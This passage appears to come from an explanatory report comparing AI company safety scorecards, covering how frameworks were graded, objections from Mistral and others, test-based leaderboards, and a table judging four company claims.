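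The highest score on deployment measures, which here means safeguards against misuse, was 40%, shared by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies tended to describe these safeguards precisely for some capability levels and vaguely for others, and none proved in advance that the safeguards would be strong enough. No company set a measurable target either, such as letting fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. Without one, a tester who finds that 3% succeed cannot tell whether the company has broken its promise.

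These scores measure how much a framework promises, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". They also reflect whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company with excellent but unpublished safeguards could therefore score below one that writes detailed promises and ignores them. Stelling and colleagues concede that outsiders can't distinguish these cases without independent audits.

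The emphasis on wording can change the rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, partly because Google DeepMind hedged more of its promises. The Future of Life Institute, which considered more kinds of evidence, gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+.

Agreement between the two scorecards about frameworks doesn't amount to two independent findings, because the institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence for that area. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in its ranking. The scores for Anthropic concern its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

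The notes behind the scores are more useful than the scores for judging an announcement. Stelling and colleagues publish the relevant quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so a tester can quickly find what a company promised. Documents can occasionally settle a claim too. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where companies usually publish such results.

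#### Objections from companies and critics

Mistral, which came last in the institute's index, objected that the method penalises open models. According to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral told Axios that businesses using its models decide how to deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that having a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk.

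Mistral has a point about deployed controls, because a bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers decides which classifier checks the requests. A verdict on that control is therefore about the bank. But this doesn't explain all of Mistral's low marks. Z.ai also lets anyone download its main model, and a version of that model scored highest on AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break regulations or company policies. Mistral's model scored worst on that test and on the other three benchmarks.

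Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework, which it could have done regardless of its business model. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the news agency AFP that his staff had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a reply to the survey, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*.

Other companies have engaged less with the method. When reporters asked about the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advanced, and xAI sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

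Axios also raises the concern that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of its experts share its worries. One of them is the president of Encode, an advocacy group. Nathan Calvin, who rejected OpenAI's reading of its own framework, is also from Encode. The experts' views probably affect grades for long-term strategy more than benchmark scores. Readers can check much of this because the institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts.

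#### Scorecards that test models

Some newer scorecards rely mainly on tests. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how well their safeguards withstand attack, but cautions that a good result covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried. The AI safety startup Gray Swan has launched a tracker that compares models' behavior on 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings.

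Such tests are much better evidence about deployed behaviour than a grade for a policy document, but a single score without a baseline can't show that an announcement changed anything. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduces a monitoring service from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, makes a similar criticism of one-off outside evaluations.

Changes in method can make even regularly published scores hard to compare over time. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that grades what companies disclose about their models, the average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. But its researchers had added new indicators and companies, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), so part of the fall may have come from these changes.

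### Four claims and their verdicts

The verdicts below apply only to the claim as worded and to the period that the evidence covers.

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI added homework reminders to ChatGPT for teenagers (August 2026) | Confirmed | Testers saw no such feature before the launch, and a reminder in 91% of runs afterwards with Study mode off |
| X stopped the public Grok account from putting real people in revealing clothing (January 2026) | Partly confirmed | Reuters found that the account produced fewer such images, but nobody had run the same test before the change |
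| Anthropic protected the weights of Claude Opus 4 with more than 100 new security controls (May 2025) | Not verifiable with the access available | A customer would see the same replies either way; a dated list of controls, checked by an auditor, could settle it |
| Google's upgraded Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro (February 2026) | Contradicted | A week later, Google named Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model behind the upgrade, and it corrected its first statement |
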